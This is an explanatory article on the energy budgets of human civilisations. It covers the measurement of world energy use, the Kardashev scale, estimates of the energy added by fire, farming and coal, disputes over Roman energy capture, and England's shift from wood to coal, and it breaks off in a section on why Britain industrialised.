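# Energy budgets and the long-run growth of civilisation: past energy leaps, the limits of one planet, and energy from beyond it

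## What is a civilisation's energy budget, and how is it measured?

A civilisation's energy budget is the energy it takes from its surroundings in a given time and the ways people use it. Human societies have enlarged theirs several times, by burning wood, by farming, and by mining coal, oil and gas, and the world total is still rising. Some writers infer that the rise must either end at the limits of one planet or continue on energy collected in space, first from the Sun and perhaps later from other stars. This inference rests partly on physics, which determines the most power a planet's energy flows can provide (its supply ceiling) and the most power its inhabitants can use there before the heat makes it unlivable (its heat ceiling). It also rests on the assumption that people will keep wanting more energy until they reach a ceiling.

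### Energy and power

Energy is the capacity to do work or give heat, and it is measured in joules. Power is the rate at which energy flows, and one watt is one joule per second. A litre of petrol holds about 32 million joules. An engine that burns it in an hour uses energy at about 9,000 watts, and one that takes a day uses it at about 370 watts.

An energy budget is a rate, so it should be measured in watts, but few sources on the subject use them. Writers on food and early societies count kilocalories per person per day, and energy agencies count exajoules per year (an exajoule, EJ, is 10¹⁸ joules). A kilocalorie is 4,187 joules and a day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 kilocalories a day is about 48 watts.

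| Rate | Equivalent |
|---|---|
| 1,000 kilocalories per day | 48 watts |
| 1 gigajoule (10⁹ joules) per year | 32 watts |
| 1 terawatt-hour per year | 114 million watts |
| 1 exajoule per year | 0.032 terawatts |
| 1 terawatt (10¹² watts) | 31.6 exajoules per year |

Energy sources can also be divided into stocks and flows. Coal is a stock, a fixed amount that people can burn as fast as their machines allow until none remains. Deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, is also a stock. Sunlight is a flow, which people can't use faster than it arrives, but using it today doesn't reduce how much arrives tomorrow.

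### What the world uses

The newest world totals come from two annual reviews that disagree. The *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), from the intergovernmental International Energy Agency (IEA), puts total energy supply at 646 EJ in 2024 and 655 EJ in 2025, or 20.4 and 20.8 terawatts. The *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), from the Energy Institute, a London-based professional body, gives 592 EJ for 2024 and 600 EJ for 2025, or 18.7 and 19.0 terawatts.

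Most of the gap comes from what each organisation counts. The Energy Institute includes only commercially traded fuels and modern renewables, while the IEA also includes solid bioenergy such as firewood. For 2025, the IEA counts 101 EJ of renewables, and the Energy Institute counts about 52 EJ when hydropower is added. This difference in renewables accounts for about nine-tenths of the gap.

Both totals measure primary energy, which is energy as people take it from nature, before losses in conversion to electricity, motion or useful heat. Useful energy, the amount left after those losses, is much smaller. In a foreword to the Energy Institute review, Phil MacDonald of the energy think tank Ember writes that two-thirds of the world's supply is wasted as heat. He adds that an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of its petrol equivalent.

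Primary energy is hard to measure consistently for sources that burn no fuel. The Energy Institute counts the heat from a nuclear reactor but only the electricity from a solar panel. According to the IEA, the world's reactors generated about 2,860 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and its solar panels nearly 2,700. Under the Energy Institute's convention, the nuclear output counts as 31 EJ of primary energy and the solar output as less than 10. A country that replaces coal plants with solar panels can therefore report falling primary energy while its people use just as much electricity.

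An older convention, the substitution method, avoids this by counting wind, solar and hydropower as the fossil fuel that would have produced the same electricity, which multiplies their contribution by about 2.5. It is easy to mix the two conventions. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (Gurovich, 2026) gives 20.16 terawatts for 2024 and describes the figure as free of substitution, yet it exceeds the Energy Institute's 18.7 by roughly what substitution would add. Any comparison of totals across decades needs to use one convention throughout, or part of the apparent growth will come from the change in method.

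Neither review counts food. The broader term energy capture covers all the energy a society takes from its surroundings, as food, animal feed, fuel, materials, wind, water and electricity. Early societies had few fuels beyond wood, so food and feed are too large a share of their energy to leave out. Food is a far smaller share today. At about 100 watts per person, the world's 8.2 billion people consume about 0.8 terawatts of food energy, around 4% of the IEA figure.

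Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, because energy never disappears and friction, electrical resistance and absorption eventually turn motion, electric current and light into heat. Burning petrol in a car heats the engine and exhaust immediately, and the car's motion heats the brakes, tyres and air a little later.

### Exponential growth

Something grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage each year, and linearly when it rises by the same amount. If a society uses power P₀ now and its use grows by a fraction a every year, then after t years it uses

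P = P₀(1 + a)ᵗ

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for t gives the time needed to reach any given power:

t = ln(P/P₀) / ln(1 + a)

With P/P₀ set at 2, this is the doubling time: 70 years at 1% growth, 35 years at 2%, 23 years at 3%.

Suppose a new source could supply a thousand times the energy the world uses now. If demand grew 2% a year, it would catch up in ln(1,000)/ln(1.02) = 6.91/0.0198 = 349 years. At that rate demand doubles about every 35 years, so ten doublings take about 350 years and multiply it by 1,024. A source that could supply a million times present use would meet demand for 698 years, because each factor of a thousand adds the same 349 years.

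Steady growth in use also makes a fuel stock run out sooner. A stock that would last N years at today's rate of use lasts ln(1 + aN)/ln(1 + a) years if use grows by a fraction a each year. At 2% growth, enough coal for 1,000 years at constant use would be gone in 154 years.

All of this depends on the percentage holding steady, and the record is too short to show that it does. Gurovich fitted an exponential curve and a straight line to sixty annual figures for world energy, from 1965 to 2024. The curve, rising 2.01% a year, and the line, rising 0.244 terawatts a year, both matched the data well, and statistical tests did not show which fit better. But starting from the 2025 level, world energy would reach 10,000 terawatts in about 310 years on the exponential curve and about 41,000 years on the straight line.

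### Energy as a measure of development

The American anthropologist Leslie White set out the best-known version of the idea that energy measures a society's development in his 1943 article "Energy and the Evolution of Culture". White held that, other things being equal, culture develops as people harness more energy per head per year, or as their tools use that energy more efficiently. He multiplied the two factors, so a society can advance without harnessing more energy if it gets more out of what it has.

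White's measure is an average per person, which can change at a different rate from the world total. In the Energy Institute figures, total supply grew by about 15% between 2015 and 2025, while supply per person grew by only 4%, from 70.1 to 72.9 gigajoules a year. The 2025 figure is about 2,300 watts, or 48,000 kilocalories a day. *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (Gray, 2021) also gives 2,300 watts per person, but for 2015, and compares it with the 100 watts a human body uses at rest, a ratio of 23 to 1. Gray did not consider this ratio especially large, since a person working hard can reach 500 to 1,000 watts.

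### The Kardashev scale

Nikolai Kardashev, a Soviet radio astronomer, came to energy from a practical question. In a 1964 paper on the transmission of information by extraterrestrial civilisations, he asked how powerful an artificial signal would have to be for ordinary radio telescopes to pick it up across interstellar distances. The answer was far beyond anything humanity could send, so he sorted possible civilisations by the power at their command. Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, reproduces the original definitions, which in watts are as follows:

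- Type I has a technological level close to that of Earth in 1964 and uses about 4 × 10¹² watts.
- Type II can harness the energy of its own star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts.
- Type III commands energy on the scale of its own galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts.

Types II and III would do the transmitting. Type I civilisations, ourselves included, would listen.

Gray's more recent calculations show why power mattered to Kardashev and how the requirement can shrink. For present searches to detect it from 1,000 light years away with a 100-metre telescope, a transmitter that broadcasts in all directions needs about 10¹⁵ watts, nearly fifty times what the whole world now uses. A large dish aimed at one star at a time needs only about 10⁸ watts, a tenth of the output of one big power station, so a civilisation that aims its signals can be detected without using power on the scale of a star's output.

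Kardashev also estimated that, if energy use grows by 1% a year, humanity would reach Type II in about 3,200 years and Type III in about 5,800. These figures follow from the growth formula. Type II is 10¹⁴ times Type I, and ln(10¹⁴)/ln(1.01) is 3,240 years; Type III is 10²⁵ times Type I, which gives 5,785. Both times depend on the assumed growth rate. Gurovich's fitted rate for the years since 1965 is twice as high, which would halve them. Gray also objects to the Type III date because parts of the galaxy are tens of thousands of light years away, so no civilisation could gather the whole galaxy's energy within 5,000 years without travelling faster than light.

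The definitions in use today are mostly not Kardashev's. In 1973 the astronomer Carl Sagan proposed decimal steps and moved Type I up to 10¹⁶ watts, with a factor of ten for each tenth of a type. Sagan attached these levels to the power a civilisation could use for interstellar communication, a condition that most later writers dropped. They also turned the steps into a formula:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

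where P is total power in watts. For the 20.8 terawatts of 2025, log₁₀ P is 13.32 and K is 0.73. The Energy Institute's lower total gives 0.73 as well, because on a logarithmic scale a dispute over 10% of the world's energy disappears in the rounding.

Whether humanity is well past Type I or far short of it depends on the definition, since world energy use is now about five times Kardashev's original threshold but about 1/480 of Sagan's. Nielsen complains that writers routinely credit Kardashev with Sagan's version, and also with a more demanding one, found in the physicist Michio Kaku's books, in which a Type I civilisation uses all the sunlight that strikes its planet. For Earth, that is about 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 17 times Sagan's threshold. Gurovich's 2026 paper still credits Kardashev with defining Type I as harnessing all the energy available on the home planet.

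| Threshold | Power (watts) | K | Years from 2025 at 1% growth | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kardashev's Type I | 4 × 10¹² | 0.66 | passed | passed |
| Sagan's Type I | 10¹⁶ | 1.00 | 620 | 310 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 1.74 × 10¹⁷ | 1.12 | 910 | 460 |
| Whole output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 | 3,070 | 1,540 |
| Kardashev's Type III | 4 × 10³⁷ | 3.16 | 5,620 | 2,820 |

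The definitions of the higher types are also imprecise. Nielsen notes that stars differ greatly in brightness, so if Type II means using the energy of "its own star", a civilisation orbiting a red dwarf needs much less energy to qualify than one orbiting a giant. Kardashev also did not make clear whether a Type II civilisation must capture its star's light or could use an equal amount of energy from elsewhere. The fixed values in watts are safer for calculations than the descriptions.

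More fundamentally, power alone is a poor guide to what a civilisation can do. Sagan suggested adding a letter rating for the information a civilisation holds, and Gurovich objects that Kardashev's scale ranks a wasteful civilisation equal to one that uses the same power for sophisticated computation. White's version is less open to this objection because it includes a term for efficiency. If engineers could eliminate the two-thirds of primary energy that is now wasted, people could keep every service they have on about 7 terawatts. White would have called that progress, but humanity would drop from 0.73 to 0.68 on the Kardashev scale.

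## How much energy did fire, farming and fossil fuels each add?

Energy statistics for Western countries go back only to the early nineteenth century, and the early ones mostly leave out the wood and straw that peasant households burned. For earlier periods, historians and archaeologists estimate energy capture from hearths, bones, houses, wages and comparisons with better-documented societies. They estimate that fire roughly doubled the energy a person used, and that the richest farming societies captured about eight times as much per head as foragers. Fossil fuels then raised energy use per head in the richest countries another sixfold. Total world energy use rose by far more than any of these factors because the population grew too.

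### Fire

An adult needs roughly 2,000 to 2,700 kilocalories of food a day, or about 100 to 130 watts. Before people used fire, food was almost the only energy they captured. According to the Pathways to Ancient Britain Project, which excavates early human sites in Britain, people first foraged on land that wildfires had burnt, later carried embers from those fires, and finally learned to light their own.

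The oldest traces of fire at human sites are about 1.5 million years old and come from two places in Kenya. *The discovery of fire by humans* treats one of them, near Lake Turkana, as a strong candidate for human use of fire because it has burnt sediment and heat-altered stone tools. At the other, Chesowanja, the evidence is a few lumps of baked clay, which a natural fire could have produced. The evidence is much firmer at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel. According to the palaeoanthropologist John Hawks, in *Sparking ancient fires*, people there built fires repeatedly about 790,000 years ago and left charred plants and fish behind. Nothing at the site shows how those fires were started.

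Barnham, in the east of England, may have the earliest evidence of people lighting fires themselves. In *Nature* in December 2025, Rob Davis, Nick Ashton and colleagues reported finding heated sediment about 415,000 years old, heat-cracked flint handaxes, and two small pieces of pyrite, an iron mineral that gives off sparks when struck with flint (summarised in Nature Asia's *Early evidence for deliberate fire-making*, 2025). Tests on the sediment pointed to repeated heating in one spot, at times to more than 700 °C. Pyrite is very rare around Barnham, so the team concluded that people had brought it there to light fires. The previous oldest evidence of fire-making, from Neanderthal sites in France, was about 50,000 years old.

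Outside specialists mostly accept that people had fires at Barnham, but some doubt that the finds prove how they lit them. Wil Roebroeks of Leiden University praised the analysis but told Metcalfe (2025), in *This could be the oldest evidence of fire-making*, that the team seemed to be "stretching the evidence". Hawks points out that the pyrite has since turned into other iron minerals, so the team had to recognise it by its shape. One of the two pieces came from the surface, and pyrite near a hearth doesn't prove that anyone used it to light a fire there. Scientific American's *Ancient humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier than scientists realized* notes that the team also found no strike marks on the flint or the pyrite.

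Dennis Sandgathe of Simon Fraser University finds the case for fire-making at Barnham convincing, but doubts that the skill was common. Excavators have found no pyrite at dozens of other sites of similar age, and Sandgathe thinks people discovered and forgot fire-making many times. The missing pyrite is weak evidence that fire-making was rare, though, because the mineral breaks down in humid air. *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis* concludes that many more discarded pieces have probably disintegrated.

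This dispute has little bearing on how much energy people used. Hawks notes that people who depend on fire mostly light each new fire from the embers of the last, and a band that keeps embers can burn as much wood as one that strikes sparks. Barnham helps to date the skill of making fire, but regular hearths like those at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov are better evidence for when fire became a steady source of energy.

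Fire may also have increased the energy people got from their food. Cooked food takes less energy to digest than raw food, so it leaves more for the rest of the body. According to the cooking hypothesis, this gain allowed early humans to evolve smaller guts and larger brains. *Burn Selection* places the first such changes, along with smaller jaws, between about 2 and 1.7 million years ago. In *Social Development*, the historian and archaeologist Ian Morris (2010) reports that *Homo erectus*, which appeared about 1.8 million years ago, had a brain about 40% larger than that of the earlier *Homo habilis* and a body weight of 62 kilograms, compared with 35.

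The main problem for the hypothesis is that these changes began before even the oldest disputed traces of fire, and about a million years before the charred food at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov. Its supporters can reply that ash and charcoal rarely survive. *Hidden signatures of early fire at Evron Quarry (1.0 to 0.8 Mya)* (Stepka, Azuri and colleagues, 2022) reports the detection of fire at an Israeli site with no visible sign of burning. But early humans were also eating more meat, which could explain part of the change without cooking. Barnham is far too young to settle the question. Live Science's *It is the most exciting discovery in my 40-year career* reports that the bones there have also disintegrated, so there is no burnt food to show what people cooked.

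The best-known estimates of the energy that fire added come from geoscientist Earl Cook's 1971 article on energy in industrial society in *Scientific American* (volume 225, issue 3). Cook estimated that the earliest humans, who had no fire, each used about 2,000 kilocalories a day, and that hunter-gatherers with fire captured another 2,000 on top of their food, for a total of 4,000 to 5,000. The extra 2,000 includes clothes, tools and shelters as well as firewood.

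Cook gave no sources for the figure of 2,000 kilocalories a day. Green wood holds 1,200 to 2,400 kilocalories per kilogram, so supplying that much energy would take 0.8 to 1.7 kilograms of wood a day. The energy historian Vaclav Smil found that twentieth-century foragers in the tropics often burned less than 500 kilograms a year, or about 1.4 kilograms a day. Cook's estimate is therefore reasonable for a warm climate, but foragers in cold regions would have needed more.

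### From foragers to fossil fuels

Cook gave only six data points, from the earliest humans to the North Americans and western Europeans of the 1970s. Morris used them as the starting point for a series that covers 16,000 years. Each of Morris's figures is an average for the "Western core", his term for the most developed region among the societies that descended from the first farmers of southwest Asia. The core moved over time, so the series does not track a single population.

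| Date | Western core | Kilocalories per person per day | Watts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | Southwest Asia | 4,000 | 190 |
| 5000 BCE | Southwest Asia | 8,000 | 390 |
| 3000 BCE | Mesopotamia and Egypt | 12,000 | 580 |
| 1 CE | Roman Italy | 31,000 | 1,500 |
| 700 | Egypt, Syria and Iraq | 25,000 | 1,210 |
| 1700 | Northwest Europe | 32,000 | 1,550 |
| 1800 | Northwest Europe | 38,000 | 1,840 |
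| 1900 | Northwest Europe and North America | 92,000 | 4,460 |
| 2000 | United States | 230,000 | 11,150 |

Between 14,000 BCE and 1 CE, energy capture per person rose by a factor of nearly eight, at an average of 0.015% a year. Between 1800 and 2000 it rose by a factor of six, at 0.9% a year. Fossil fuels multiplied energy capture by slightly less than farming did, but the annual growth rate was about sixty times higher. They added 192,000 kilocalories per person per day, compared with 27,000 from farming.

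"Farming" and "fossil fuels" are loose labels for these two rises. Farming societies also smelted metal, sailed ships, built water mills and burned far more wood than foragers did. By 1800 northwest Europe already got about 7,000 of its 38,000 kilocalories from fossil fuels. All these figures measure energy captured. They understate how much people gained in heat and motion, because an open hearth wastes much more of its fuel than a modern boiler.

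Morris worked from the best-documented periods to the worst. He took the figure for 2000 from official statistics and based those for 1800 and 1900 on fuel and population data. He acknowledges that his figure for 1700 is a guess. It falls between Cook's 26,000 for the late Middle Ages and his own 38,000 for 1800, and he supports it with evidence of better houses, more household goods and longer working hours.

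People can't live for long on much less than 2,000 kilocalories of food a day, which sets a minimum for energy use in 14,000 BCE. Morris added about the same amount for everything else. He reasoned that people using much less energy would have left poorer remains than archaeologists have found, and people using much more would have left richer ones. He filled most of the gaps by comparing excavated settlements of different dates.

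Archaeology led Morris to lower one of Cook's figures, the energy captured by the farmers of 5000 BCE, from 12,000 kilocalories a day to 8,000. If energy capture had risen to 12,000 by then and kept growing at a plausible rate, it would have reached about 30,000 by the late Bronze Age, nearly the level that Morris gives the Roman Empire at its height. Archaeologists now know that people took thousands of years to domesticate crops and to learn to manure fields, rotate crops and plough with animals.

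In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, Morris (2022) reports gathering evidence for the last sixteen millennia and consistently arriving at numbers close to Cook's. This supports Cook only to a limited extent, because the 2010 series started from Cook's numbers.

Morris's breakdown for 1900 probably gives fossil fuels too small a share, though the total may be about right. It attributes 41,000 of the 92,000 kilocalories per person per day to fossil fuels and 43,000 to wood and other plant material. Morris converts Britain's coal use in 1903, which was 4.36 tons per person, to roughly 40,000 kilocalories a day. But good coal holds about 7,000 kilocalories per kilogram, so the true figure is more than 80,000. Food and animal feed would bring Britain's total to about 92,000 even without any wood.

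### The dispute over Rome

The Roman figure is the hardest to defend, because different methods give very different results. One method uses the historian Walter Scheidel's calculations of how much wheat a labourer could buy with a day's pay, and converts that wheat into energy. A day's wages were worth between 15,500 and 43,000 kilocalories in the city of Rome, and between 12,000 and 30,000 in Pompeii. The average was about 25,000.

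The other method starts from economic output. Historians estimate how much food people needed, add a percentage for other goods and government spending, and express the total as an amount of wheat. For the whole empire, this gives only about 4,400 to 7,600 kilocalories per person per day. Italy was richer than the provinces, and its figure might be as high as 12,700.

The two methods disagree partly because they measure different people. The output figures cover everyone in the empire, including children and poor provincials. The wage figures are per worker and cover a few occupations in two Italian towns. If a wage worth 25,000 kilocalories supported a family of four, it came to about 6,000 per person, which is within the range of the output estimates.

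Morris argues that both methods, especially the one based on output, seriously underestimate Roman energy use because neither fully counts the fuel and building material that families gathered for free. The output-based estimates add at most 75% to food energy to cover all other uses. Cook's figures imply an addition of more than 300% even for an ordinary advanced farming society, and Morris chose about 400% for Italy. With food and feed at about 6,200 kilocalories, adding 75% gives a total of 10,850 and adding 400% gives 31,000. Most of the difference between the low estimates and the figure in the series therefore comes from this percentage.

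Archaeology supports a high percentage but can't give an exact figure. Lead pollution from smelting and the number of shipwrecks both peaked in Roman times. Monte Testaccio, a single dump in Rome, holds the remains of 25 million olive oil pots. These finds are good evidence that Romans consumed far more than earlier Mediterranean peoples, but they are hard to convert into kilocalories.

Firewood use is a more direct check. If 25,000 of the 31,000 kilocalories came from sources other than food, each person needed the equivalent of 2.5 to 3.2 tonnes of air-dried wood a year. By Smil's figures, farming societies in climates colder than Italy's often used about 2.5 tonnes. But in a 2010 book on Rome and America, Smil put Roman fuel use at 180 to 200 kilograms of wood a year, or less than 2,000 kilocalories a day. Smil also wrote that Americans now use thirty to fifty times as much energy as Romans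 did, which implies a Roman total of 4,600 to 7,700 kilocalories a day. Morris objects that this would put Rome among the simplest farming societies on record.

*Book: Energy and Civilization* (Strata of the World, 2018), a blog summary of a later book by Smil, gives a higher figure of about 650 kilograms of wood per person per year for the city of Rome in 200 CE. That comes to between 5,100 and 6,400 kilocalories a day, and food and feed would bring the total to about 12,000. Building materials, metals, wind and water power would add something, but are unlikely to account for the remaining 19,000. Morris's own estimate for a large classical Greek house, spread over a thirty-year life, is 1,375 to 2,750 kilocalories a day, and several people shared the house.

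The Roman figure of 31,000 is therefore probably too high. If it was nearer 12,000, farming had tripled energy capture by Roman times, and the eightfold increase came only with early modern Europe. The evidence for 1700 is stronger. In the eighteenth century, people in northwest Europe and North America each burned 3 to 6 tonnes of wood and other plant fuel a year, or roughly 22,000 to 43,000 kilocalories a day. A factor of eight is therefore reasonable for a rich farming region with cold winters.

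Morris puts the margin of error at probably under 10% and definitely under 20%, arguing that larger errors would lead to absurd comparisons. For example, raising every Western score by 20% and lowering every Eastern one by as much would make imperial Rome almost as developed as industrial Japan in 1900. This test used an index that combined energy with city size, military power and information technology. It can detect only errors that favour one region over the other, because the comparisons would look much the same if the ancient figures for both regions were too high. Morris's estimate for Rome and Smil's 2010 estimate differ by a factor of four to seven.

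Morris's overall pattern of slow growth before 1800 and very fast growth afterwards is more reliable. One check halved the rise during the first millennium BCE, which lowers the figure for 1 CE to 25,500. The change is hardly noticeable on a graph that runs to 2000.

### Were early farmers better off?

A person can eat only so much, so most of the energy that farming added per person had to come in forms other than food. In Cook's estimates, this non-food energy rose from 2,000 kilocalories per person a day among hunter-gatherers to 8,000 among early farmers and 20,000 among the advanced farmers of late medieval Europe. Some of the increase in food energy went to feeding livestock, since it takes about ten kilocalories of feed to produce one of meat.

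Farming greatly increased the food people could get from a hectare of land. In the short run it may also have increased the food per person, but families soon used up the surplus by raising more children. Skeletons show that early farmers were on the whole less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them, as Morris notes, probably in part because cereals had replaced a more varied diet. Later improvements had similar results. By 2000 BCE, irrigated barley fields in Mesopotamia may have returned thirty seeds for each one sown, but population seems to have grown as fast as the harvests.

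It is harder to tell whether early farmers produced more food per hour of work than the foragers they replaced, since neither group recorded their hours. Researchers have to rely on modern foragers. Fieldwork found that the San of southern Africa obtained about 2,140 kilocalories per person per day in relatively little time. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins used such evidence to argue that foragers were affluent, since they could satisfy their wants with little work. *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"* disputes this, citing foragers whose leisure came at times when they couldn't hunt and went hungry. Modern foragers also live mostly on land that farmers didn't want, so they may be poorer than those who lived in the fertile valleys where farming began.

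The evidence is better for houses and goods. At Abu Hureyra in Syria, archaeologists found the postholes of flimsy huts from about 12,000 BCE beneath a sturdy mudbrick house from about 8000 BCE. By 4500 BCE, a fairly typical house at Tell Madhhur in Iraq covered 170 square metres. Morris estimates that total energy capture per person rose from 5,500 to 11,000 kilocalories a day between 9600 and 3500 BCE, while the food supply was at best stagnant.

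This difference between food and other energy helps to explain a disagreement among historians. The economic historian Gregory Clark wrote that the average person in 1800 was no better off than one in 100,000 BCE. Much of the evidence on food and health supports him. In a 2022 paper, Morris accepts that people in Columbus's time were typically no better nourished than those of 4000 BCE, but estimates from excavated houses that their material goods had roughly tripled. Clark's claim is much less convincing when it includes housing, tools and fuel.

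### Population and energy per person

Morris writes in the 2022 paper that, in Cook's estimates, energy use per person rose by three orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, from 2,000 kilocalories a day to 230,000. That is a 115-fold rise, which is only slightly more than two orders of magnitude. The lower figure is for an early human without fire, and the higher one is for a modern North American. Measured from a forager who had fire and used 4,000 kilocalories a day, the rise is about 57-fold.

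The jumps are larger in the world total, which is population multiplied by energy per person. Estimates of the world's population just before farming range from about 1 million to 10 million. Five million people using 200 watts each would have used about a billion watts in total, roughly the output of one large power station.

In 1800, about a billion people used about 0.7 terawatts of fuel, mostly wood, and ate about 0.1 terawatts of food, or 800 watts each. In 2024, the world's 8.2 billion people used 20.4 terawatts by the IEA's count and ate another 0.8, or about 2,600 watts each. These totals leave out feed for working animals, which would raise the figure for 1800 more than the one for 2024.

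| World | Population | Watts per person | Total (terawatts) | Kardashev score (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, about 10,000 BCE | 5 million | 200 | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| Mostly farming, 1800 | 1 billion | 800 | 0.8 | 0.59 |
| Present day, 2024 | 8.2 billion | 2,600 | 21 | 0.73 |

From the foraging world to 1800, population grew 200-fold and energy use per person fourfold, so total energy use grew 800-fold. From 1800 to 2024, population grew about eightfold and energy use per person a little more than threefold, so the total grew about 26-fold. Over the whole period, the total grew about 21,000-fold, with population contributing a factor of about 1,600 and energy use per person a factor of 13. The total would have grown about 100,000-fold if the foraging population was 1 million, or about 10,000-fold if it was 10 million, but population would still be by far the larger factor.

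Population and energy use per person were linked. Farming fed more people on the same land, and fossil fuels later did the same through fertiliser and transport. Because so much of the extra food from farming went to additional people, energy use per person alone leaves out most of farming's effect.

The world average has also risen by a factor of only 13 since the foraging period, compared with 57 in the Western core. In 1800 the core used a little over twice the world average. By 1971, according to the summary of Cook's article in Scientific American, the United States had 6% of the world's people and used 35% of its energy, or nearly six times the world average per person. The gap has since narrowed. The American Geosciences Institute gives 300 million British thermal units per person for the United States in 2017, or about 10,000 watts, compared with a world average of 75 million in 2015.

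Fossil fuels increased energy use less than sixfold in some places. In the Eastern core, energy capture nearly tripled, from 36,000 kilocalories a day in 1800 to 104,000 in 2000. Morris locates this core in China and Japan in 1800 and in Japan by 2000. In 2015 Indians used 19 million British thermal units each, or about 640 watts, but official figures for poorer countries can miss a good deal of fuel. For example, international forestry statistics leave out the wood that villagers gather for themselves, according to the Encyclopédie de l'énergie.

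Using the Western core to represent humanity therefore overestimates total energy use. If all 8.2 billion people in 2024 had captured energy at the American rate from the year 2000, the world would have used about 91 terawatts, more than four times the actual amount.

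## Did earlier societies hit energy ceilings, and how were these passed?

Before people burned coal on a large scale, they got nearly all their energy from plants. The energy supply of farming societies therefore had a ceiling set by how much grew each year on the land they could reach. As societies approached this ceiling, food and fuel gradually became more expensive. Britain was the first country to rise far above it, by burning coal. Historians disagree about whether coal started Britain's industrial growth, kept it going, or came into wider use because the economy was already growing.

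### The organic economy

In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, the historian E. A. Wrigley (2010) calls economies that depended on plant growth "organic". Their food, firewood, animal feed, wool, leather and timber all came from the land. Even potters and ironworkers, whose raw materials were minerals, needed wood for heat. Wind and water added little. In early nineteenth-century England and Wales, they supplied only about 12% of non-coal energy.

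Plants turn only 0.1 to 0.4% of the sunlight that reaches them into plant matter. The sunlight that falls on the United Kingdom in a year carries as much energy as 23 billion tons of coal, so by Wrigley's estimate the country's plants could capture the equivalent of only 20 to 80 million tons. Wildlife ate some of that, and people had no use for much of the rest. In the 1850s British mines produced 74 million tons of coal a year, close to the upper estimate for all the country's plant growth.

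Each use of land competed with the others. More sheep meant less grain, which is why Thomas More complained that sheep were eating up men, as Wrigley recalls in a summary for VoxEU. Draught animals saved labour but needed pasture, which left less land for human food. In Mexico in the 1930s, farmers working by hand spent 1,140 hours on a hectare of maize, while those with oxen spent 380 hours and used the animals for 200. Hunger also reduced the work people could do. A man needs about 1,500 kilocalories a day just to stay alive, so cutting his diet from 3,500 to 2,500 halves the energy he has left for work.

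The economists Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo concluded that growth must eventually stop itself. A growing population has to farm poorer land or work the good land harder, and either way each extra worker adds less than the one before. Better methods could delay the end of growth but not prevent it. Wrigley doubts that any fully settled organic economy kept up growth of even 0.5% a year, which would have multiplied its output by twelve in 500 years.

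### How much woodland would have replaced coal?

The woodland needed to replace a given amount of coal is

A = C × h / y

where C is the coal burned in a year, h is the weight of dry wood that gives as much heat as one ton of coal, and y is the weight of dry wood that an acre can supply every year without running down. Wrigley puts h at 2 and y at between 1 and 2 tons.

In 1800 England mined about 11.2 million tons of coal. Replacing it would have taken 11.2 million acres of woodland at the higher yield, or 35% of England's 32 million acres, and 22.4 million acres, or 70%, at the lower yield. The historian Paul Warde (2025) argues in *The rise of coal* that managed trees would have had to cover all of England, because people around 1800 burned about ten times as much coal as wood and woods covered about a tenth of the country. These estimates differ by a factor of three, but even the lowest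 would have taken a great deal of farmland. By the 1850s English output was nearly 52 million tons, and replacing it would have taken woodland 1.6 times the size of England, even at the higher yield.

This calculation assumes that people would have burned just as much fuel without coal. But expensive wood would have made them burn less, move some industries abroad, or import timber. The acreage is therefore a good measure of how far coal took England beyond what its land could supply, but not of how the economy would have developed without coal.

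Wrigley's figures for energy capture per person, which come from Warde's research, show how completely coal accounts for the increase:

| England and Wales | Food, feed, wood, wind and water (watts per person) | Coal (watts per person) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1560s | 540 | 60 | 610 |
| 1600s | 440 | 100 | 540 |
| 1700s | 470 | 470 | 940 |
| 1750s | 430 | 680 | 1,110 |
| 1800s | 350 | 1,310 | 1,660 |
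| 1850s | 240 | 2,810 | 3,060 |

Each date except the 1560s stands for the first decade of its century or half-century. Excluding coal, energy per person fell by more than half over three centuries. Part of that fall came from households switching from firewood to coal, so energy per person would have fallen less if coal had never existed.

### Evidence that societies reached a ceiling

Morris's series for the Western core is weak evidence that organic economies had an energy ceiling. In the series, energy capture per person reached 31,000 kilocalories a day in Roman Italy and did not pass that level until about 1700, so two advanced farming societies seventeen centuries apart seem to have levelled off at the same point. But the Roman figure is probably too high. If it was nearer 12,000, energy capture rose slowly over those centuries instead of levelling off.

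Even if Morris's figures are right, they measure energy per person, while land limits the energy available per hectare. If a plague kills a third of a population, the survivors have more land each and can capture more energy per head, though the ceiling has not moved. The decline after Rome may also have had political causes. The series follows one region at a time, and Morris notes in the 2022 paper that Song dynasty China reached the Roman level by about 1100, six centuries before northwest Europe did. Some people in medieval China burned coal too, yet China did not industrialise then.

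Warde finds that England was not running out of wood in the sixteenth century, though writers at the time complained that it was. Landowners neglected many woods and cleared others for farmland, which earned more rent, but the firewood supply still grew by about 0.1% a year until the middle of the eighteenth century. Coal output grew more than ten times as fast. By Warde's account, coal overtook firewood in the 1660s and 1670s, though in an earlier essay, *The organic economy* (2024), he thought it had probably passed wood and peat by the 1640s.

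People in England switched to coal because it was cheaper, long before wood ran out. A miner could dig more fuel in an hour than a woodcutter could cut, coal did not need months of drying, and a wagonload of it held much more heat than a wagonload of wood. Limited land still had some effect, by making firewood more expensive. Between the 1580s and the 1610s, the price one large Westminster household paid for firewood rose by more than 80%, while the price of coal in London hardly changed.

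### Why Britain industrialised

Stern (2020) notes that economists and historians still disagree about how much coal contributed to British growth. Some of the disagreement arises because they ask different questions. One is whether coal set off industrial growth. Another is whether growth would have stopped without coal. A third is whether coal use rose because of growth that had begun for other reasons.

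Wrigley treats coal as a condition for growth. He thinks the important question is why growth continued when every earlier spell had ended. He leaves aside law and science because he sees no way to weigh them against energy.

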